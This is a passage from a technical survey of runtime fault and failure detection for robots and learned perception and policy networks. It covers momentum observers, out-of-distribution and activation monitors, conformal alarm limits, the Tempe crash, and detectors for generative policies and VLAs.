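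CUSUM works better than a fixed limit when a fault is small compared with the noise and lasts. For large, abrupt faults, a fixed limit is at least as good, because a jump of 8σ crosses the 5.3σ limit almost at once, while the sum takes two or three samples to reach its threshold of 15. CUSUM can also miss a fault whose residual doesn't persist. For example, the parity residual's single spike of 6σ would add only 5.5 to the sum. If the model has a constant error larger than κσ, the sum will keep climbing on a healthy machine until it triggers a false alarm.

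### The momentum observer for robot arms

A robot arm that works near people should stop when it hits someone. People can touch it anywhere, and covering it with touch sensors is expensive. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, compare methods that detect contact using only the sensors inside the arm. They rate an observer based on the arm's momentum as the best, and report that commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB have used their methods.

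Leaving out friction, the arm obeys

*M*(*q*)*q̈* + *C*(*q*, *q̇*)*q̇* + *g*(*q*) = τₘ + τₑₓₜ

Here *q* is the list of joint angles, and *q̇* and *q̈* are their velocities and accelerations. *M* describes the arm's inertia, *C* the forces that arise from its own motion, and *g* gravity. The motors apply the torques τₘ, and anything that touches the arm adds τₑₓₜ. Solving for τₑₓₜ directly requires the accelerations, but most arms measure only position, and differentiating position twice amplifies the noise too much.

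Momentum avoids the problem, because *p* = *M*(*q*)*q̇* needs only velocities. It changes at the rate

*ṗ* = τₘ + τₑₓₜ − β, where β = *g* − *C*ᵀ*q̇*

Everything here except τₑₓₜ comes from measurements or the model. The observer computes

*r*(*t*) = *K* [ *p*(*t*) − *p*(0) − ∫ (τₘ − β + *r*) d*s* ]

with the integral running from 0 to *t*. The bracket compares the arm's actual momentum with the momentum it would have if the motor torques, β and the current estimate *r* accounted for everything. Differentiating both sides and inserting *ṗ* gives

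*ṙ* = *K*(τₑₓₜ − *r*)

The residual *r* rises when it is below the external torque τₑₓₜ and falls when it is above, so it follows τₑₓₜ smoothly, with a time constant of 1/*K* for each joint. With *K* = 50 per second, a sudden external torque of 10 N·m pushes the residual past a threshold of 2 N·m after 4.5 ms and brings it to 6.3 N·m after 20 ms.

The momentum observer's response also doesn't depend on the arm's posture. When Haddadin and colleagues simulated the same 10 N·m disturbance in two postures, the momentum observer gave the same curve both times, while the curve from an observer based on joint velocity changed.

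Each joint has its own residual, and together they indicate where the contact occurred. A push on the forearm loads the shoulder and elbow but not the wrist joints, which are further out. Likewise, if someone hits link 4 of a seven-joint arm, the residuals of joints 5 to 7 stay at zero. The software finds the last joint whose residual exceeds its threshold and attributes the contact to the link that joint moves. This method assumes a single contact. It can also identify the wrong link, because a force whose line passes through a joint's axis produces no torque at that joint.

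Finding the exact contact point on the link takes more measurements. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) considers a two-joint leg that moves in a plane. A contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position), but the joints give only two torques. The paper proposes adding a force and torque sensor at the base of the leg.

Thresholds matter as much here as for the encoder. Haddadin and colleagues suggest moving the arm for a long time without contact, recording the largest residual at each joint, and adding a small margin. This gives few false alarms, but the arm may miss light touches and respond late to soft ones. Lowering the gain *K* suppresses noise but slows detection. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) notes that a badly chosen gain can also cause false contact alarms, and combines joint and inertial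 sensors to avoid the trade-off between noise and detection speed.

The arm's model also doesn't include the boxes that the warehouse robot lifts. A 5 kg box held 0.8 m from the shoulder adds about 39 N·m of torque at that joint, so the software must add the box's weight to the model or every lift will look like a collision.

The same residual also detects weak motors. If a motor delivers less torque than the software commanded, the shortfall enters the equation in the same place as an external torque, so the residual alone cannot distinguish a weak motor from a gentle push. De Luca's *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* describes an experiment in which one motor of a small two-link arm lost 10 per cent of its power for 0.3 s. The fault was apparent in the residual but not in the joint positions. Because the signal was noisy, the software reported a fault only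 after the filtered residual had stayed above its threshold for 0.02 s.

### Learned detectors of hardware faults

Limit checks miss some hardware faults because each reading looks normal by itself. For example, they can't detect a sensor stuck on a value within the normal range. Conventional spacecraft software usually detects such a fault only when its consequences appear elsewhere, and by then the spacecraft may need a more drastic recovery.

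Airbus and its partners studied a learned detector of faulty sensor readings for Astrone KI, a concept for a drone-like spacecraft that would fly over the surface of an asteroid. *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024) describes the detector, which monitors an accelerometer and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), used here to measure rotation. All the data came from simulated flights along random straight paths over a flat asteroid surface. The team made readings freeze at their last value or jump to a random one, on one axis or all three, with or without added noise. Each fault lasted 30 to 110 samples.

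The detector is a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in its input. It receives the last 180 samples from both sensors, together with their rates of change, and outputs "fault" or "no fault" for each sensor. It needs both signals because a constant reading doesn't always mean a fault. In straight flight, the IMU reading may not change, but the accelerometer reading still varies with the asteroid's gravity. The onboard software triggers a recovery action only after the network has reported a fault for 27 consecutive samples.

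*Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the project, compares the network with a single decision tree, whose rules engineers can read. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of faults that the method caught. The last row counts recovery actions instead of the network's individual outputs.

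| Method | Accelerometer precision | Accelerometer recall | IMU precision | IMU recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Neural network with the 27-sample wait | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Every accelerometer fault the tree missed was a stuck value with added noise. The tree checks for a rate of change near zero, which the noise hides. Most of the network's difficulties were also with these faults, but it missed far fewer of them.

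The good scores probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The validation data came from the same simulation procedure as the training data, so they don't show how the network would handle a real sensor. The recall in the last row also excludes faults that the network recognised but reported for fewer than 27 samples in a row, even though these faults triggered no recovery. Precision depends on how common faults are, and the simulation left only 305 samples between faults. At a precision of 0.99, there are 99 correct recovery actions for every false one. If faults were 1,000 times rarer and false alarms came at the same rate, only about 9 per cent of recovery actions would be correct. Neither paper compares the network with an observer or a parity relation, so the results don't show that learning works better than a physical model for this fault.

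The designers keep conventional FDIR running alongside the network, and they chose to detect stuck values partly because this arrangement suits that fault. If the network misses a stuck sensor, the limit checks will eventually respond to the consequences. A false alarm is worse because it could put a healthy spacecraft into safe mode, so the team tuned the detector to favour precision over recall. They describe the technology as experimental and not yet dependable enough for operations. Engineers cannot determine the network's limits from its weights, and even a slight change in the input data may require retraining. The existing software therefore receives the network's output as one more monitored value, which the standard mechanisms can ignore or switch off, and conventional FDIR still handles recovery.

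A network can also predict the next sensor readings, *ŷ*, instead of classifying the data as normal or faulty. Gallon and colleagues review detectors that do this and compare the residual, the difference between predicted and measured readings, with a threshold. The prediction is still a black box, but engineers can inspect the decision rule and examine the residual as they would any other. Gallon's team chose direct classification because its output was easier to connect to the spacecraft's existing rule of waiting for several consecutive alarms.

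### Why there is no such residual for "person"

All the physical residuals above compare quantities linked by laws of mechanics or electricity. No such law gives an expected value for the statement "that object is a person", because the category covers things of many shapes, sizes and colours. A mannequin in a work vest can have the same outline and position as a worker.

Physics constrains some of the values a network reports with a label. A person has a limited range of heights and cannot move from 3 m away to 8 m away in a tenth of a second. A monitor can check these limits, and a violation shows that something in the report is wrong. But a report that passes can still be wrong, since a mannequin labeled as a person also has a plausible height and speed.

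Such checks also apply only to objects the network detects. If it misses a crouching worker, the monitor has no height or speed to test. If the arm then struck the worker, the momentum observer would register the collision, but only after contact, and the residual could look the same as if the arm had struck a shelf.

A second network could supply an expected label, but the comparison would only measure whether the two learned models agree, so the residual would be zero whenever both missed the same worker.

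## Detecting errors in learned perception

When a monitor has no expected label to compare with a perception network's output, it can only collect indirect evidence that the output may be wrong. The monitor turns this evidence into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit. The evidence can come from the training data, other networks, the activity inside the network, or physics and other sensors.

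### Distance from the training data

Before a network labels an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers can run the training images through the finished network and record the mean features μ of each class, along with the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around those means. For a new image with features *z*, a common score is the squared **Mahalanobis distance** to the nearest class:

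*s* = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to that feature's usual spread. If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 in the first feature adds 1 to the score, and a deviation of 2 in the second adds 16.

Detectors that rely on a network's features can miss unfamiliar objects because the network is trained only to separate its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with those of the cats. A randomly chosen dog had a higher Mahalanobis score than a randomly chosen familiar image only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

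Larger networks had the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has, and it still could not fully separate the two in the harder sets. Measuring distance along only the most useful feature directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images hurt with others, so engineers can't choose them in advance without knowing what the robot will encounter.

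Distance also does not reveal errors on familiar images. Rueß points out that it gives zero uncertainty for a training image, even when the network gets that image wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used a network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The simplest score is the network's own confidence, but *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. An **ensemble** is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the training data settle the answer but may differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

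One way to measure it uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* = 0.5 and zero when the network is certain. The disagreement is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the individual entropies. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that an object is a person:

| Image | The four probabilities | Average | Disagreement |
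|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred figure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| An unfamiliar machine | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.86 bits |
| A crouching worker whom all four miss | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 bits |

For the blurred figure, the networks all give scores near 0.5, so there is no disagreement, but the average of 0.5 indicates that the image is ambiguous. The crouching worker is a common-cause failure that produces neither disagreement nor an average near 0.5, so the ensemble gives no warning. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles don't fix the underlying problem.

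Object detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then score each one. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for lidar-based detection, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate region, so there is no confidence value to check. An ensemble helps in that case only if at least one of its networks proposes the missed object.

### Neuron activation patterns

A monitor can also look inside the network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, use the fact that many neurons output either zero or a positive number, so each is effectively off or on. They build the monitor after training, in three steps:

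1. Run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store every on-off pattern that occurs in a layer close to the output.
3. Add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons.

With three neurons, a stored pattern 001 and γ = 1, the monitor also accepts 000, 011 and 101. In operation, it raises an alarm if the current pattern is not in the set for the class the network assigns. The storage method becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class.

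They tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19 per cent of the validation images wrong. The last column follows from their other figures:

| Tolerance γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues highlight the result for γ = 2, where the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4 per cent of images. It also misses 84 per cent of the errors. At γ = 0 it catches most errors, but about nine out of ten alarms are for digits that the network read correctly. The method guarantees that any pattern it reports as new really is new, which Cheng and colleagues consider helpful for certification. However, a new pattern can still lead to a correct label.

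Later work varies what the monitor stores and which layers or features it checks. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes an alternative that records each neuron's minimum and maximum over the training data. *TRIM* reports that early layers of lidar detectors are more informative than late ones because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse laser points. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features that a prediction normally relies on are present, since an image can look valid and produce a confident output without them.

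None of these monitors will detect an error if the network's internal activity is also normal. For example, a mannequin in a work vest may activate the same neurons as a worker.

### Conflicts with physics, time and other sensors

The remaining evidence comes from outside the network. Besides the limits on height and speed from the previous section, a monitor can check consistency over time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) mentions a monitor that looks for abnormal sizes and positions, labels that flip, and objects that disappear. If the warehouse robot's network detects a person 3 m away in nine frames and nobody in the tenth, a tenth of a second later, the person is almost certainly still there. If the laser scanner still measures an object at the same place, an error is even more likely.

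This check misses persistent errors. A network that overlooks a crouching worker in every frame gives consistent outputs, and the scanner can't distinguish the worker from a pallet. A conflict between sources also doesn't show which one is wrong, which makes the fault harder to isolate.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had made of her. The main steps were:

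| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
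| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, and the software logged no sensor or system failure. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

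The pedestrian's label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, so a monitor that counted label changes could have raised an alarm. Her movement was even better evidence of an error. Each prediction that she was stationary conflicted with her next measured position, and the difference between the two is a residual that a monitor can compute without classifying her. But the crash record doesn't show how often harmless objects changed labels on other trips, so it can't establish whether an alarm based on label changes would have been usable.

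When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told the NTSB that this delay was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The car travelled about 19 m during that second. When suppression began, it was moving at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the woman. Stopping from that speed takes about 27 m at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², so the car could no longer have stopped in time. Under the idealised assumption that the brakes reached full force at once, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of the actual 39 mph. After the second had passed, the design still did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the severity of a crash, so the software only planned a gradual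 slowdown and sounded an alert. The operator, the main safeguard in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking cannot prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

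### Setting the alarm limit

Uber handled false alarms with a fixed delay. **Split conformal prediction** instead sets the alarm limit from recorded scores, and it works for any of the signals above without assuming Gaussian noise.

Suppose engineers record 99 deliveries on which the robot's perception worked properly, keep them separate from the training data, and note the highest score in each. They want no more than 5 per cent of healthy deliveries to cause an alarm. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the limit. In general, with *n* runs and a false alarm target α, the position in the sorted list is

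*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The next healthy delivery adds a hundredth score. If all 100 deliveries took place under the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks 96th or higher, and the probability of that is 5 in 100.

The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 deliveries the engineers might have recorded. For nine in ten of those sets, the false alarm rate will be between about 2 and 9 per cent. Stricter limits need more data, and a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 deliveries requires at least 999 calibration deliveries. If the engineers calibrated on single frames instead of whole deliveries, the 5 per cent rate would apply to each frame, which at ten frames a second would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average.

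This calculation places no bound on missed errors, because the calibration runs contain no errors. A monitor that drew its score at random would still meet the target by stopping 5 per cent of healthy deliveries, but it would catch only 5 per cent of the faulty ones. How many errors a monitor catches depends on the signal, and engineers have to measure that separately on runs where the network was wrong.

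The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. New lamps might raise the scores on every delivery even though the network still works well, and the robot would then stop far more often than planned. Sinha and colleagues warn that confidence measures are generally hard to keep calibrated under such shifts. They also note that a robot's inputs are correlated in time. A car's network may be trained on many kinds of weather in random order, but a single trip usually has only one kind. Similarly, the guarantee for a limit set from 99 sunny mornings doesn't extend to a dark afternoon.

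### Unusual inputs and actual errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors, whether or not the input is unusual, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. They consider this a better target than detecting out-of-distribution inputs, by which many researchers judge monitors. An error on a labelled image is clearly defined, but nobody can say exactly when an input becomes out-of-distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent, with no obvious boundary.

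Their accuracy figures show how much the two targets can differ. At those rates, the network would make 63 errors on 1,000 original images and 196 on 1,000 images from the first brightening step. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject all 1,000 brightened ones, which would catch 76 per cent of the errors but also discard 804 correct answers. If only one image in 100 were brightened, the same detector would catch about 3 per cent of the errors, because almost all errors would occur on original images.

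Guérin and colleagues ran a broader version of this test with two network designs and 27 sets of unusual images, which contained new classes, degraded images, or images altered by an attacker. They simulated a perfect detector by using the true label of each image as usual or unusual. Even with new classes, where the network cannot be right, this detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, and it did worse on the other sets.

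They then compared six real monitors. The results differed depending on whether they counted unusual images or errors, so how well a monitor detects unusual images is a poor guide to choosing one. They also found that a monitor caught slightly more errors (77 per cent instead of 75) when they left misclassified training images out of its definition of normal. All these experiments used image classification, and for five of the six monitors the team chose the best alarm limit already knowing the correct answers, so a monitor on a robot would probably do worse.

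Later research has strengthened the case against relying on the detection of unusual inputs. Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods cannot match the perfect detector in Guérin's experiment, because a classifier's features and confidence don't show whether an image comes from a different source. The network can be unsure about a familiar image that is ambiguous and confident about a strange one. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual images did not remove the problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five detectors of unusual inputs on a learned robot policy. Their balanced accuracy at detecting failures was only 0.54 to 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5.

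Dario and colleagues would keep both kinds of monitor and add a third that checks the specified operating conditions. In the warehouse, the third monitor would respond if the lighting fell below the specified level. A detector of unusual inputs might respond to a new floor coating under normal light, and an error monitor should respond when the network misses a worker in a familiar scene. This seems a sensible compromise, because engineers can count errors only on labelled images, and the robot will encounter things that those images don't include. But engineers should still judge the whole arrangement by how many errors it catches, including errors on ordinary images.

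### Which errors matter to the robot

Even a monitor that caught every error would raise many alarms that the robot could ignore. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone is unlikely to collide with an unfamiliar bird that its network misses far away, but missing a nearby tree can cause a collision. They argue that engineers should use every available sensor to determine how an error affects the whole robot's decisions.

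For the warehouse robot, the time to criticality gives a rough estimate of how much a missed frame matters. When the robot is moving at 2 m/s and a person is 10 m ahead, it has 4.5 seconds before it must brake, or 45 frames at ten frames a second, so one missed frame hardly matters. At 3 m it has 1 second, and the rest of the loop already uses most of that, so a few missed frames can cause a collision. The alarm limit for the same perception error should therefore be lower at short range.

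The robot can also avoid conditions in which its network is unreliable. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone could avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. They add that a fallback needs its own safety analysis, since a drone that responds to an alarm by landing might come down on a busy road. They considered most of these system-level problems open in 2022.

### Does monitoring need adapting to learned parts?

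Rueß claims that runtime verification needs no adaptation to learned components. This is true for a speed limit, as the section on fault models showed. It is also true for the rule "keep 1 m away from every object" if the robot measures distance independently of the perception network, for example with a laser scanner. Engineers can then retrain or replace the network without changing the monitor.

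Dario and colleagues explain that traditional safety monitors work when engineers can measure the relevant state and write down the hazard. The rule "the label is correct" is hard to monitor this way because in computer vision there is often no straightforward way to measure the state without a neural network. Rules about individual neurons' values don't help much either, because nobody can connect them to a hazard.

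Rueß lists activation patterns and distance from the training data as ways to measure a network's uncertainty. Both are specific to one trained network. Engineers who retrain it have to rebuild the monitor and recalibrate its limit, because the stored features and patterns no longer apply.

Rules about measured distance can also interfere with a robot's task. The warehouse robot has to come within 1 m of a shelf to pick up a box, so it can't keep 1 m away from everything. Its designers would like to replace the rule with "keep 1 m away from people", but that rule depends on the network's labels.

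## Detecting failures of learned robot policies

The warehouse robot's learned policy outputs movements, which are harder for a monitor to check than labels such as "person", and it may never produce a label.

Such policies usually learn by imitation. People operate the robot through a task many times, and engineers train a network to reproduce the recorded movements. Many recent policies are also generative, meaning that they turn random numbers into a movement that suits the current images, so the same images can lead to different movements. The network outputs a short sequence of future movements, called an **action chunk**. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the network generates a new one from new images. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that also take a written instruction, work the same way.

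Many movements are acceptable, so a monitor can't subtract a single expected movement from the actual one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of picking up several objects in any order, grasping from the side or from above, and passing an obstacle on the left or right.

Errors also build up over time. If the gripper closes a centimetre off centre, the box hangs at an angle, the next image differs slightly from the training images, and the next movement is a little worse. Each step can look normal even when the robot is about to drop the box.

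A task can also fail without any unusual images, for example when the robot places a box on the wrong shelf. Unusual images don't always lead to failure, either. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy that closes a box with two simulated mobile robots. When the size of the box was changed, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs, but three monitors that measured how far the images differed from earlier ones flagged every run.

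### Erratic motion and steady lack of progress

Agia and colleagues divided policy failures into two kinds and built a monitor called Sentinel with a separate detector for each. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, perhaps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until the robot hits it. In the other kind, the robot moves consistently but does not accomplish the task, for example because it stalls or drifts away from the object.

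The detector for erratic motion, STAC, uses the overlap between chunks. If a chunk covers 16 steps and the robot executes 8 of them before replanning, the last 8 steps of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one describe the same moments. Each time the robot replans, STAC samples many chunks from the policy and measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one over the shared steps. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit that 95 per cent of successful runs stayed under.

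To detect a lack of progress, Sentinel sends the video so far to a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that answers questions about images. The prompt also contains the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. When given a single image instead of a video, the VLM (GPT-4o) classified every run in the box task as a failure.

The two detectors complement each other. STAC caught 99 per cent of failures in box-closing tests, where most failures were erratic, but only 44 per cent in tests where most failures were a lack of progress. Adding the VLM raised detection in the latter tests to 93 per cent, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, GPT-4o caught 9, and together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The combined result is encouraging, but with so few runs the true detection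 rate could be as low as about 70 per cent.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response. That is reasonable when a robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, but the warehouse robot can travel 28 m in 14 seconds, so a monitor this slow can't protect people from a robot that drives the wrong way.

### Scores learned from successful runs

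Provoking failures to collect training examples can damage the robot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a framework that trains detectors only on successful runs. It computes a score from the policy's inputs, outputs or both, and flags a failure when the score exceeds a time-varying limit set by conformal prediction.

Their best score, logpZO, comes from a second network, which the team trains to turn observations from successful demonstrations (image features and the robot's joint and gripper positions) into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length ‖*Z*‖² of the network's output *Z*, which is usually larger for unfamiliar observations. Another score, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on data from successes. The score is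 the difference between the two networks' outputs, which grows on unfamiliar data.

Xu and colleagues tested these scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single score chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

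The limits worked poorly under new conditions on the real robot. When the team changed the start of the task, for instance by crumpling the towel and putting a spatula next to it, limits calibrated on ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating in each new setting helped but requires successful runs there. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

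FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the policy both encounters a run of unfamiliar observations and is uncertain about what to do. It measures unfamiliarity with RND on the policy's own image features, and uncertainty by sampling many action chunks and calculating the entropy of the movements.

Entropy works better than variance here because good options can lie far apart. Suppose half the sampled movements pass 20 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 20 cm to the right. Their standard deviation is 20 cm, but they occupy only two positions, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over the 40 cm in between, most may hit the obstacle. The standard deviation falls to about 12 cm, but with bins 5 cm wide the entropy rises to 3 bits.

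Römer and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on the same runs of five tasks. Three were simulated, and in the other two, real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. The table gives averages over all five tasks. Detection time is the share of the time limit that had passed at the alarm, counting only failures that the method caught.

| Score | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
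|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| FIPER, observations only | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| FIPER, actions only | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both required | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Results varied by task, from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. The average of 0.78 combines a 91 per cent detection rate with false alarms on 35 per cent of successful runs. FIPER got these results with a time-varying limit that doesn't carry the conformal guarantee. With a guaranteed limit, false alarms fell to 16 per cent, but the detection rate fell to 72 per cent and the average alarm came later, at 0.47. Even 16 per cent exceeds the team's targets of 1 to 10 per cent, probably because many successful test runs took place under changed conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover.

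Requiring both signals can also lead to missed failures. A policy that consistently heads for the wrong shelf has low entropy, so FIPER will probably not raise an alarm, even if the images are very unfamiliar. Raising an alarm on either signal would cover this case, but in the same tests that rule flagged 95 per cent of successful runs.

### Classifiers on a VLA's internal features

A detector calibrated for one task has limited use for a VLA, which may receive a new instruction every minute. *SAFE* (2025) tests whether a single detector can cover many tasks, including ones it wasn't trained on. The detector uses the features in the VLA's last layer, just before the network converts them into movements. In a plot of these features, failing runs of different tasks clustered in the same region.

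SAFE trains a small classifier on the features of both successful and failed runs. One version gives each time step a value between 0 and 1 and adds the values up. Another uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, to output a single value between 0 and 1. Engineers have to label each run as a success or a failure, but not mark when it went wrong. The classifier takes less than a millisecond per step, whereas sampling ten action chunks instead of one made one VLA, π0-FAST, 2.2 times slower.

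The simulated tests covered three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on ten household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and a version of π0 on tasks from a second simulator. SAFE's training left out three of the LIBERO tasks and a quarter of the second simulator's tasks. The table includes only methods that worked with all the VLAs, and shows how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, where chance is 50 per cent.

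| Method | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of ten sampled movements | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| logpZO, adapted to use failed runs too | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| Distance to the nearest stored features | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| SAFE, LSTM version | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| SAFE, summing version | 81.4% | 78.0% |

On the training tasks, SAFE was hardly better than comparing features with stored examples. Its advantage is mainly on unseen tasks, where it leads by only about 4 percentage points, and other methods did slightly better with two of the VLAs. *SAFE* also reports that the summing version performed best on a real arm, in 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. The unseen tasks were new tasks for the same robot in the same kind of scene, so it remains unclear whether the detector would carry over to a different robot or from simulation to reality.

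Another weakness of the summing version is that some of the separation between failed and successful runs may reflect how long they lasted. The score can only rise, and failed runs often continue until the time limit while successful ones end early. Römer and colleagues found this effect in other scores that add up over a whole run.

Two later methods need few or no recorded failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses none. It combines the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features with the consistency of successive action chunks that the policy has already generated, and reports that this often outperforms much slower methods in simulation and on real robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains on failures, but on a real robot it had at most 11 for one task and 14 for the other. Its monitor ranked a failed run above a successful one 84 per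 cent of the time, with 13 per cent false alarms. Because there were so few runs, the interval for the 84 per cent figure extends from 64 to 100 per cent.

### Vision-language models that judge progress

A monitor that uses only video and the written instruction needs no access to the policy's internals, so it works with any controller. In 2024, using GPT-4o as the monitor meant a 14-second delay. RoboMonitor (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a smaller specialised model, takes about 0.2 seconds. It uses the last eight time steps of video to estimate which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has failed, and whether the task is complete.

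The team first trained the model on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. It learned to predict future image features from the robot's commands, to infer the commands from changes in the images, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. The team then trained it on a few runs in which people had labelled the phases, failures and completion. This second stage also penalised estimates that switched back and forth between phases. In a test on another model, this training method reduced false phase changes from 15 to 5 per cent.

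Ajith and colleagues compared RoboMonitor with Qwen3-VL, the general model it is built on, and Robometer, a model that rates robots' progress. All three received the same labelled runs from four tasks, including packing reels and inserting electronic components. The figures below are average precision for failures, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all alarm thresholds.

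| Monitor | With 52 labelled runs | With 100 labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 45.9% | 72.0% |
| Robometer | 59.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 46.4% | 61.0% |

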